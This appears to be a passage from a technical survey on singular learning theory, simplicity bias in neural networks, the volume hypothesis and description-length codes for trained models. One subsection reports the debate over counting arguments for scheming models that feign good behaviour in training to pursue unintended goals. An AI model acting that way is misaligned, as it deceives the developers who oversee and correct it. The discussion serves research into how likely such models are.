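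They tested the prediction on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. At each checkpoint, they rounded the parameters to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of intervals, n_q, for which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. They estimated the local learning coefficient separately, using noisy gradient steps to sample parameters around their trained values. The estimate was proportional to the resulting rise in average loss.

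Within each model, n_q increased with the estimated coefficient. Linear fits had an R² of at least 0.98, but they excluded some checkpoints. The formula predicts that the number of bits, log₂ n_q, is linear in the coefficient, while the results section describes n_q itself as linear. The two relationships can be hard to tell apart over a short range.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker results:

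- A cruder rounding method, whose range extended to the largest parameter, gave worse linear fits.
- When they replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with larger coefficients generally tolerated less compression, but the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model.
- Noise proportional to each parameter mostly behaved as expected, while noise of equal size on every parameter gave a more complicated pattern.
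- The results of removing attention heads, which are components of a transformer, were too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

Training time seriously confounds this correlation. The estimated coefficient rises during training for most of the models, and plots of n_q against training step look much like plots of n_q against the coefficient. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the coefficient predicts compressibility better than the number of training steps does.

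The estimates are also far too small to be taken literally: they are in the hundreds, for models with up to billions of parameters. With a coefficient of 500 and 6.9 billion parameters, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter at a tolerance of 0.5, whereas rounding each parameter to one of two values takes one bit. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that values this low are unrealistic and that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings, so they compare checkpoints only within one model and with the same settings. Their results support using the coefficient to rank those checkpoints, but not to calculate a description length.

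Exact values would be a better check, but theorists know them for few networks, mainly deep linear ones, where the sampling method can be accurate. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper bounds for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions, and notes that an earlier bound was sometimes far from the known value.

### When the coefficient favours complicated functions

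A low learning coefficient need not belong to a simple function, as Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, points out. Skalse's example is a machine with 15 parameters that computes

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

If the only training example is f(1) = 1, then the constant 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lowest learning coefficient, even though the constant is the natural guess, because x⁴ needs only θ₁ to be 1 and each of the other products can be zero in several ways.

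The calculation needs a correction. If one of these functions is the true function and the inputs vary, the loss behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five polynomial coefficients. Each error contributes 1/2 to λ, whether the correct value is 0 or 1, so λ = 5/2 for all five functions. Only the multiplicity differs. It is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant, so x⁴ has a larger tolerance volume, but only by a power of log(1/ε).

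The smaller machine f(x) = ax⁴ + b³ illustrates Skalse's point with λ itself. For the constant 1, both parameters are ordinary and contribute 1/2 each, so λ = 1. For x⁴, the correct value of b is 0, and an error in b adds b⁶ to the loss. Since b⁶ ≤ ε holds for a range of b proportional to ε^(1/6), b contributes only 1/6, and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. This lower λ means that the machine favours x⁴, purely because of how its designer parameterised it.

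Skalse therefore calls the theory's error guarantee "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". The guarantee is that expected error will be low relative to the machine's own prior, which is useful only if that prior suits real problems. On this view, the explanation of why networks generalise must come from the parameter-function map.

Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the coefficient already depends on the map, the prior and the data distribution, and that an error of about λ/n is a substantial result about generalisation. This is correct, but the general theory doesn't determine how large λ is for a particular network on natural data.

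In reply, Murfet separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, which Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't yet answer this, though it reduces part of the question to why λ is small in those cases, and accepted that some introductory posts could mislead readers on this point.

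Another reply in the same discussion gave a reason to expect low coefficients and simple functions to go together in real networks. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends. If two neighbouring pieces lie on the same straight line, the bend between them disappears, and its position can move without changing the function. Functions with fewer visible bends thus leave more parameters free. Skalse agreed that the correlation probably holds for neural networks, but pointed out that this is an additional fact about their maps, not a consequence of the general theorems.

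Skalse also objected to taking the limit of infinite data. Classical learning theory already guarantees that many learners generalise with enough examples, and the puzzle is why networks generalise from data sets that are small relative to what they can express. Murfet considers the formula's accuracy at realistic sample sizes an empirical question, and reports that the formula has worked surprisingly well in small models.

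*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that the approximation's error at finite data could grow exponentially with the number of parameters, and that the limiting formula requires the singularity to be exact. The loss a²b² + 0.000001(a² + b²) illustrates the second problem. At a tolerance of 0.0001, its tolerance volume is almost the same as that of a²b², which has λ = 1/2. The small extra term makes the true learning coefficient 1, but this shows only at tolerances far below a millionth, so the exact coefficient would be misleading for a learner with 10,000 examples.

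## Measuring the shares in neural networks and testing whether training follows them

The theorems leave a wide gap between the largest and smallest share a function could have. In a small network, we can narrow this gap by drawing random parameters and counting how often each function comes up. This doesn't show whether the shares matter for trained networks, since nobody trains a network by drawing parameters at random.

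### Counting functions in a small network

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. Each function is a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2^128 of them, about 3 × 10^38. The procedure is simple:

1. Draw all weights and biases from a fixed distribution, Gaussian or uniform.
2. Run the network on the 128 inputs in numerical order and write the outputs down as a string.
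3. Repeat this between ten million and ten billion times, and take the fraction of draws that gave a string as that function's share.
4. Estimate each string's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, and plot share against complexity.

Every function with a large share had a low complexity, and the largest share at each complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity rose. The choice of parameter distribution made little difference. The r-th most common function had a share close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of the number of functions, so the most common function accounts for about 1% of the draws. If the formula holds at every rank, the rarest function's share is about 39 orders of magnitude smaller, but a sample of ten billion draws can span only ten of those orders.

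Larger networks with random parameters almost never produce the same function twice, so we can't estimate a function's probability by counting how often it appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process approximation. As a randomly initialised network's layers get wider, its outputs on any fixed set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, which can be used to estimate the probability of a given labelling. They drew 250 labellings of 1,000 photographs from a four-layer convolutional network and compared each labelling's estimated probability with its critical sample ratio, the fraction of inputs that have a differently labelled input close by. Labellings with lower ratios were far more probable.

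### A bias towards lopsided functions

A string of 128 zeros is simple, but it is also lopsided, and a network might favour it for that reason alone. In their 2019 paper, Mingard and colleagues proved that a bias towards lopsided strings exists. They took a single threshold unit with n binary inputs and no bias term, whose weights come from a distribution that is symmetric about zero in each coordinate. If t is the number of the 2^n possible input strings that the unit labels 1, then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

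In the proof, the sizes of the weights are drawn first, then their signs. For given sizes, each of the 2^n sign patterns produces a different t. With two inputs and the first weight larger in size than the second, two positive weights give t = 3, a positive first weight and a negative second give t = 2, the reverse signs give t = 1, and two negative weights give t = 0. Because all sign patterns are equally likely, all values of t are too.

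With seven input bits, constant 0 therefore has a share of 1/128. Only seven of the functions that the unit can compute output 1 on exactly one of the 128 possible inputs, and their average share is 1/896. Far more functions output 1 on about half the inputs, and their average share is smaller still because the total for each value of t is the same 1/128. Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

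Unlike the upper bound on shares, this theorem establishes that a bias exists. But lopsidedness is a crude measure of simplicity. The string 010101… is balanced and very simple, and a learner that only favoured unequal counts would not prefer it to a random balanced string. Among functions with the same t, Mingard and colleagues often found a further bias towards low Lempel–Ziv complexity, though it was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks on target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and the error still tended to rise with the target's complexity, so lopsidedness is only part of the explanation.

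### What sampling misses

Sampling reaches only the most common functions. By the rank formula, about 100 million functions are common enough that we expect to see each at least once in ten billion draws, and their combined share is about a fifth. The other four fifths belong to functions too rare to measure individually. A function that turns up once in N draws gets an estimated share of 1/N, even if its true share is a billion times smaller, so Valle Pérez and colleagues removed such points from their plots.

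The compressor also introduces errors. For example, the seven functions that each copy one input and ignore the rest have equal shares if all first-layer weights come from the same distribution, because relabelling the inputs turns one function into another. Yet their Lempel–Ziv estimates differ. In numerical order, copying the first input gives 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, estimated at 21 bits, while copying the second gives alternating blocks of 32, estimated at 28 bits. Listing the inputs in a scrambled order would make both strings look nearly random. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the order is not a property of the function, but consider its effect negligible when the order is simple.

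The compressor also gives its highest scores to some strings that have structure it cannot detect. Networks learned these functions better than truly random ones, so their bias seems to follow regularities that Lempel–Ziv misses. Share also correlated with other measures, such as the size of a short Boolean formula for the function, so the downward trend is not just a result of using one particular compressor.

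The evidence for the slope of the trend is weaker. Each measure needs its own constants a and b, so a straight upper edge on a logarithmic plot does not establish that a function's share is close to 2^(−K). The additive constant in K also matters with tables this short, so the experiments support only a bias towards strings that have low complexity under a particular compressor.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

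The exact slope matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. If a function of complexity k bits has a share proportional to 2^(−k), every level of complexity gets about the same total share. If shares fall only as 2^(−0.9k), the 120-bit functions together get about a thousand times the share of the 20-bit functions, even though each 20-bit function is still far more probable than each 120-bit one.

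*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) varied the bias of a fixed architecture by changing σ, the standard deviation of the Gaussian from which the initial weights were drawn. The network had ten layers of 40 neurons with the activation function tanh, which squashes every value into the range from −1 to 1. In the ordered regime, where σ is small, tanh is almost linear and two similar inputs become more alike at each layer. In the chaotic regime, where σ is large, most neurons sit near −1 or 1, and a small difference between two inputs grows at each layer until their outputs are unrelated. The functions produced in this regime tend to look like random strings. Changing σ barely affects ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit and larger weights mostly just scale the output up.

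At σ = 1, the total share was nearly the same at every level of Lempel–Ziv complexity. At σ = 8, nearly all random settings computed complex functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the average share is 3 × 10^(−39), so each of them had a share of only about 3 × 10^(−14).

They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the network with σ = 8 made many more errors than the one with σ = 1. It usually ended with a function more complex than the target, while the σ = 1 network usually ended with one simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets, as expected, since a preference for simple functions doesn't help there.

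Mingard and colleagues made the difference clearer by discarding every learned function above a chosen complexity and raising this cap step by step. Once the cap passed the target's complexity, the error of a learner with no bias grew in proportion to the cap. The error of the network with σ = 1 hardly changed, because the network rarely learned the complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

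The prior also predicted the complexity of the functions that training found. A function that errs on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is about 0.1% for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions with the lowest error and multiplied the average by the total share at that level. The result resembled the distribution of complexities over 1,000 training runs, for both values of σ and for several targets and training set sizes. Using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

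A larger σ changes the prior, but it also makes gradient descent start from a different place and follow different gradients, which could in principle cause the higher error. The agreement with the Bayesian prediction counts against this explanation, since the prediction uses no information about gradients. The evidence against it is weaker for real images. Networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs also made more errors as σ rose, but these systems were too large for the researchers to calculate the prediction.

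*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this work, describes the bias as strong enough to counteract the growth in the number of functions. The abstract of the journal version says it exactly counteracts that growth. The data show a nearly flat total under one compressor, which fits the preprint's wording better. Mingard, Rees and colleagues could not make the bias much stronger than normal, so the effect of an excessive preference for simplicity remains untested in this setting.

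### Training compared with Bayesian sampling

If training picked a random setting from among those that fit the data, it would find each fitting function in proportion to its share. Valle Pérez and colleagues first tested this on the seven-input network, with training sets of 118 inputs. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the parameters using a small batch of examples at a time, did not reach zero training error on this task, so they used Adam, a popular variant, and another variant that concentrates on the examples the network gets wrong. The probability of finding a function by training agreed closely with its Bayesian probability when the Gaussian process prior assumed weights and biases with a scale of 10, but the agreement was significantly worse with a scale of 1.

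In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues ran the comparison on larger networks and several data sets. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits from 10,000 training images. They treated its labels on 100 test images as its function, so a network that fits the training data could have any of about 10^30 functions. They trained the network up to a million times from different starting points, and drew a million functions from the Gaussian process conditioned on the same training data.

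The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. SGD found 913 of the functions in the Bayesian sample, and these accounted for 99.96% of the Bayesian probability and 97.7% of the SGD probability. The average error was 1.61% for Bayesian sampling and 1.88% for SGD. Correlations were similar for other architectures and for data sets of clothing images, film reviews and radar signals.

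This agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10^30 makes it seem. Mingard and colleagues observed that errors on different test images were roughly independent, and that some images were much harder than others. A function's probability is then approximately a product of one factor per image, so any two learners with similar error rates on each image will give whole functions similar probabilities. Two competent classifiers might have similar error rates for reasons unrelated to parameter volume.

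The same paper also tested a third learner, the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in the limit of infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Its average error of 1.69% was between those of the other two, but the functions it found covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability. The test can therefore detect when learners with similar error rates find different functions. Bayesian sampling matched SGD better than this idealised form of gradient descent did.

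The comparison covers only functions that training finds repeatedly. More than half of all labellings of 100 images contain between 47 and 53 errors, and neither method will sample any of them. The Gaussian process assigns them extremely low probabilities, but Mingard and colleagues only conjecture that SGD does the same. The Gaussian process also only approximates a finite network. Mingard and colleagues cite work by Wenzel and colleagues that sampled finite networks instead and found larger differences between Bayesian and SGD-trained networks.

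### Finding fitting networks without gradients

A more direct test avoids Gaussian processes. It uses guess and check, the random search for a fitting setting that Buzaglo and colleagues analysed, and measures the resulting network's error on new data. If that network predicts as well as a trained one, gradient descent isn't needed to explain good prediction. The volume hypothesis is the claim that the two predict equally well, so named because it attributes good prediction to the large volume of good settings.

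*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting early results. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that guess and check matched gradient descent and improved with width. In 2024 Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment. In their own tests, guess and check did worse than gradient descent, and width helped only gradient descent.

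Guess and check is impractical for all but tiny training sets. A network with no bias towards the correct labels would fit 32 two-class examples about once in four billion draws, and 600 ten-class examples once in 10^600. The Wang–Landau algorithm, which comes from physics, is a better method. It moves through the parameter settings by changing a few parameters at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination with a lower estimate, but often rejects a move to one with a higher estimate. Each visit raises the estimate for the current combination. When the algorithm visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly proportional to the true numbers of settings.

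Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied it to a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among settings with no training errors, those with very high test accuracy took up the largest volume. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a related method on a range of models and often found that the accuracy with the largest volume was at least as high as that of well-tuned SGD.

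Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the studies disagreed because their training sets differed in size. They estimated the number of settings at each test accuracy for convolutional networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, with some 76,000 to 152,000 weights. The longest runs took more than three weeks. These are the test accuracies for their base network, where the "random" column gives the accuracy shared by the most settings that fit all the training examples:

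| Data set | Training examples | Random | Full gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Even with 30 examples, the typical network that fit the training data beat the 10% accuracy of random guessing among ten classes. Networks trained by gradient methods were roughly twice as accurate. The gap narrowed with more data, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

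Most of the narrowing occurs between 30 and 300 examples, and between 300 and 600, SGD's lead grew slightly in three of the six combinations of network and data set. Measured as a ratio, the gap on handwritten digits widened. The typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. The experiment covers only binary weights and at most 600 examples, so it cannot establish whether the gap eventually closes. Mingard and colleagues found nearly equal errors with 10,000 digits, which suggests that the gap can become small, though they used a different kind of network and only two classes.

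For one simplified model, Alexander and colleagues used a proof instead of sampling. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix, meaning one with few independent rows, from a limited set of measurements. The learner represents it as a product of several larger matrices, which correspond to a network's layers. As the width grows, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Earlier theorems show that gradient descent does well on such problems, so the choice of optimiser provably matters here.

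The reason is easiest to see for two linear layers. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, so in a very wide network the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers, and measuring some combinations of them gives no information about the others. Increasing the depth has the opposite effect, so the architecture alone can make the prior useless or excellent. A product of many random matrices tends to stretch space along a single direction, which makes it close to a low-rank matrix, and Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check approaches perfect recovery under a suitably normalised prior.

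### Volume around a trained network

Even the Wang–Landau method is far too slow for a language model. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead measured a tolerance volume around a single trained parameter setting. They moved away from that setting in many random directions, stopping in each when the predictions differed from the original by more than a small tolerance. They used the distances to estimate the volume, weighted by the distribution from which the network's initial parameters were drawn.

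Raw estimates of this kind are almost always much too small. The region is long in a few directions and narrow in most. In a space with millions of dimensions, the long directions account for most of the volume, but random sampling almost never picks them. Scherlis and Belrose used statistics that the Adam optimiser already collects to sample flatter directions more often. This raised the estimates greatly, and because the method rarely overestimates by much, they treat higher values as more accurate. They don't know how much too low the estimates still are.

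For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million parameters, the estimated share was 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per parameter, more than twice the size of a file that stores each parameter in 16 bits. Part of the excess may come from the remaining error in the estimate, and part from weights that training has moved far from their initial distribution.

The estimates also disagree with those from singular learning theory. As Scherlis and Belrose reduced the tolerance, the volume for Pythia 31M shrank as it would for a regular model, with an exponent of about 15 million. Urdshals and colleagues estimated exponents in the hundreds for Pythia models. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the gap comes from measuring differences in predictions instead of loss, or from the Gaussian prior, which cuts off the flat directions.

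The method may still be good enough to compare two networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and another with an added incentive to fail on a separate "poison" set of images. Both fitted the training data, and the poisoned network had the smaller volume at the end of training, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, its volume had been larger because the incentive slowed its learning.

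A network that occupies a smaller volume can predict better. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that earlier experiments added wrongly labelled examples to a training set. They added correct examples instead. The resulting networks also fit the original, smaller set, and they predict better while occupying a small volume. A random search on the smaller set would nearly always find one of the more common, less accurate solutions. More data rule those solutions out, which is consistent with the improvement of randomly chosen fitting networks in Pakman and colleagues' table.

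All these estimates cover only the region around one parameter setting, so they are lower bounds on a function's share. The share also includes every other region that computes the same function, such as those we get by reordering the neurons in a layer.

### Counting networks with unintended goals

A dispute in AI safety depends on which of these quantities we count. Some researchers worry that training could produce a scheming model, which behaves well during training only because this serves some other goal. One counting argument for expecting this is that many goals would give a model a reason to behave well in training, and its developers intended only a few of them. If training picks among the models that fit, it will probably pick one with an unintended goal.

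Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Nearly all functions that fit a training set are wrong about half the time on new two-class data. Only about one in 10^25 of the possible labellings of 100 test images has three errors or fewer, yet trained networks routinely achieve this accuracy. Since giving every function equal weight leads to a false prediction about ordinary networks, Belrose and Pope saw no reason to trust the same method for predicting an AI's goals.

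Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that one should count parameter settings rather than functions. The argument then no longer implies bad generalisation, because a function that memorises its training labels and guesses elsewhere needs many parameters fixed at particular values, so few settings compute it. An unintended goal need not require so many fixed parameters, so the argument about goals might still hold.

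Hubinger's version is better if training follows the shares even roughly, but it replaces an easy count with one that nobody has done. Suppose there are about a million (2^20) unintended goals, and each takes 15 more bits to specify than the intended one. If shares fall as 2^(−K), the unintended goals together have 2^5 = 32 times the share of the intended one. If each takes 25 more bits, the intended goal has 32 times their combined share. A difference of ten bits per goal therefore reverses the conclusion, and the upper bound on shares is nowhere near that precise for a real network.

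The experiments don't supply the missing numbers either. Mingard and colleagues identify a function by its labels on test images from the same source as the training images. Two models that agree on such images and differ only in situations that training never included would therefore count as the same function. Measuring their separate shares would require inputs on which they differ and a way to find parameter settings that produce each model. Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates may eventually help detect scheming, but they have compared networks only on ordinary images and text.

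## Computing the description length of a trained network

The volume estimate for Pythia 31M came to more than twice as many bits as the model's parameter file. Much shorter descriptions of trained networks exist, and each gives an upper bound on the complexity of the network's function, up to a constant.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the inputs of a training set, and Alice has to send Bob the labels. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several ways to do this on two standard image collections. Without a network, each label takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, because there are ten equally likely classes. The total is 199,000 bits for the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST and 166,000 bits for the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. A network compresses the labels only if Alice can send both the network and the labels in fewer bits than this.

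Memorising the labels doesn't count as compression. Random labels almost certainly have no code much shorter than the plain one, so describing the network must take at least about as many bits as the network saves on the labels.

### Rounded weights sent in two parts

Alice can send the weights θ first and then the labels, encoded with the network's predictions. The length is

L(θ) − the sum of log₂ p_θ(y|x) over all examples (x, y).

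The length of the second part is the network's total log loss on the training set. The first part, which encodes the weights, is usually far too long. A million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits, nearly 200 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training labels take without a network. Even at one bit each, the weights take six times as many bits as the labels.

Rounding the weights to a few values and giving the common values short codewords shortens the description. If 90% of the weights are 0, 5% are 1 and 5% are −1, a code matched to these frequencies uses 0.15 bits for each 0 and 4.32 bits for each 1 or −1, an average of 0.57 bits per weight.

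Weight decay, the common practice of adding a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, amounts to a crude code of this kind, as Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), showed. Round each weight to a multiple of a small width t, and encode it with a Gaussian of mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A weight w then takes

log₂(σ√(2π)/t) + w²/(2σ² ln 2) bits.

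With σ = 1 and t = 0.01, a weight of 0 takes 8.0 bits and a weight of 2 takes 10.9 bits. Only the second term depends on w, and its sum over all the weights is the weight-decay penalty. Hinton and van Camp called the scheme "a terrible waste of bits" because it gives every weight the same precision, including weights that hardly affect the predictions.

Alice can also train the network only within a random subspace of parameter space. Bob can generate the subspace from a seed, so Alice sends only the network's coordinates within it. A network reached 90% accuracy on MNIST with 290 coordinates of 32 bits each, or 9,280 bits in total.

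Two-part codes need only the finished weights, so they suit networks whose training nobody can rerun. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best rounding methods compress language models to 4 bits per parameter or fewer with little loss of performance. The code length still grows in proportion to the number of parameters, however little the network has learned. A network with billions of parameters trained on only a few examples must have a short description, but rounding its weights will not produce it.

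### Noisy weights and recovered bits

Hinton and van Camp's remedy was to make the precision of each weight part of what the network learns. Training produces a distribution Q for each weight, which is wide if the predictions hardly depend on that weight. Alice and Bob also agree beforehand on a distribution P for coding weights. The procedure is:

1. Alice uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value for each weight from its Q.
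2. She sends these values with the code for P, and then sends the labels with the help of the resulting network.
3. Bob now has the inputs and the labels, so he runs the same training procedure and obtains every Q.
4. From each Q and the value drawn from it, he works out which random bits Alice used.

Alice subtracts the random bits from the total because they could have been a useful message. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) credits this bits-back argument first to Wallace, in 1990, and then to Hinton and van Camp.

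The net cost of a weight is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which is the average of log₂(Q(w)/P(w)) when w comes from Q. The whole message takes

the sum of KL(Q‖P) over all weights + the average log loss of the noisy network on the labels.

Let P have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25. At a precision of 0.001, Alice sends 11.5 bits on average and Bob recovers 10.0, so the weight adds 1.5 bits to the description length. A finer precision increases the bits sent and the bits recovered by the same amount. A weight that the network doesn't use can keep Q equal to P, in which case it adds nothing to the description length.

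Blier and Ollivier note that the length of the bits-back code is never less than the total loss of a Bayesian learner with prior P, and equals it only if Q is the exact posterior. If the initial weights are drawn from P, the bits-back length is therefore an upper bound on the total loss of a learner that uses the shares of functions as its prior.

Hinton and van Camp tested the method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements. They trained a network with 521 weights on only 105 cases. Its squared error on new molecules, as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average, was 0.967 with ordinary weights and no penalty, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay, and 0.286 with noisy weights.

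They found an even shorter description than the good result by setting all the weights except the output bias to the same negative value, but that network ignored its input and had a relative error of about 1. Training reached this solution unless they began by counting only 5% of the description length of the weights and raised the proportion gradually. They called this a serious embarrassment, either for MDL or for their way of describing weights. With so few cases, a correct description of the regularity may take more bits than it saves under this code.

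Blier and Ollivier found the bits-back code disappointing on images too. The network that gave the shortest description of CIFAR-10 classified at most about two thirds of new photographs correctly. Memorising labels did not shorten the message, however. When they replaced the MNIST labels with random ones, the message grew to the length of the plain label code, and the weights contained no information. With the true labels, about half of the message described the weights.

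### Sending a model through its training data

The prequential code never sends any weights. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. She sends the first block of labels without a network, and both train on it. She then encodes the second block with the trained network's predictions, both train on the two blocks together, and so on. At the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the same final network as Alice. The length is

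t₁ log₂ K + the sum over later blocks of −log₂ p(labels of the block | network trained on all earlier blocks),

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K here is the number of classes.

For example, let there be 800 labels from two classes:

| Block | Labels | Bits per label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 |
| 4 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

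The total is 260 bits, compared with 800 without a network. The length depends on how well the network predicts new labels at each stage, so a network with millions of weights can have a short code if it learns quickly.

These are Blier and Ollivier's results for real images, in thousands of bits. The three two-part figures count only the weights, so the full messages would be longer.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
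|---|---|---|
| Labels without a network | 199 | 166 |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Two-part, random subspace | over 9.3 | over 92.8 |
| Bits-back | 22–24 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

The networks with the shortest prequential codes correctly classified 99.5% of new digits and 93.3% of new photographs. For regular models, classical theory predicts that two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes all have about the same length, but neural networks don't satisfy its assumptions. It is unclear why bits-back compresses so much worse. Treating the noise in each weight as independent may be too crude, the optimisation may be imperfect, or the exact Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one.

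Large networks often predict badly after seeing only a few examples, and later savings have to offset the extra bits this adds to the code. On CIFAR-10, the best network's predictions beat the plain label code after 1,000 examples, but its cumulative code length didn't match the plain code's until 5,000. Switching between models during transmission shortens the code.

The description length also leaves out whatever Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Blier and Ollivier reported the architecture and training settings that compressed best, so strictly Alice should send a few more bits to identify them. The program for the training procedure is longer, and it acts as the additive constant.

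### A code for the model alone

A prequential code describes the data and the final network together. Researchers often estimate the network's portion by subtracting the bits the final network would need to encode the same data from the total length. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. Qiu and colleagues call it a heuristic, because a receiver could not rebuild the network from the remaining bits.

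The full prequential code is a poor measure of a language model's description length because it also encodes every unpredictable detail of the training text. For models of 100 million parameters trained on two billion tokens, Qiu and colleagues found that this code was longer than a file storing each parameter in 32 bits. Their requential code replaces the real training data with data that take fewer bits to describe.

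Bob's network, the student, generates a list of candidate batches from a random seed that he shares with Alice. Alice also has a teacher, typically a similar network that trains on real data. She picks a candidate in such a way that her choices follow the teacher's distribution, and sends only its position in the list. She and Bob then train their copies of the student on that batch and repeat. If the teacher's distribution at step t is Q_t and the student's is P_t, the step takes on average at most

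KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21 bits.

Suppose a batch contains a million independent binary tokens, each of which is 1 with probability 0.75 under the teacher and 0.5 under the student. The divergence is about 189,000 bits, and the other two terms add about 40. Once the student's probability has reached 0.74, the divergence for a batch of the same size is about 380 bits. If the real data follow the teacher's distribution, a prequential code would take a million bits per batch when the student's probability is 0.5 and about 812,000 when it is 0.74.

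In the experiments, the requential code took 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than the prequential one, and fewer than 4 bits per parameter in total. Larger models also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, a result that no code that assigns bits to each parameter could show. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) had already used requential estimates, and lowered them by freezing the teacher whenever it got too far ahead of the student.

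The code describes the student, so for a network trained in the ordinary way it gives the length of a student that imitates the network, not of the network itself. Finding a suitable candidate takes time exponential in the divergence. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculate the length without sending anything, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. The length never falls, even if the student later forgets something it learned early on.

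A researcher who can rerun training should use the prequential code to test whether a network compresses its labels, and the requential code to measure the description length of a generative model alone. Bits-back is more useful as a penalty during training, because its code length changes smoothly with the weights.

### What the subtraction measures

The heuristic difference is called regret in coding theory. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the prequential regret as the prequential code length minus the trained network's code length for the same training labels. If the final network in the 800-label example needs 0.01 bits per label, or 8 bits in total, the regret is 260 − 8 = 252 bits.

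Their theorem relates this number to a description length for the parameters. Keep the training inputs X fixed, draw the labels Y from their true distribution P(Y|X), and train a network. Repeating this gives a distribution over trained parameters, T(θ|X). The description length of θ is −log₂ T(θ|X), the length of its ideal codeword under that distribution. For deterministic training, the theorem states that

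expected regret ≥ expected description length of θ + expected KL(P‖Q_preq),

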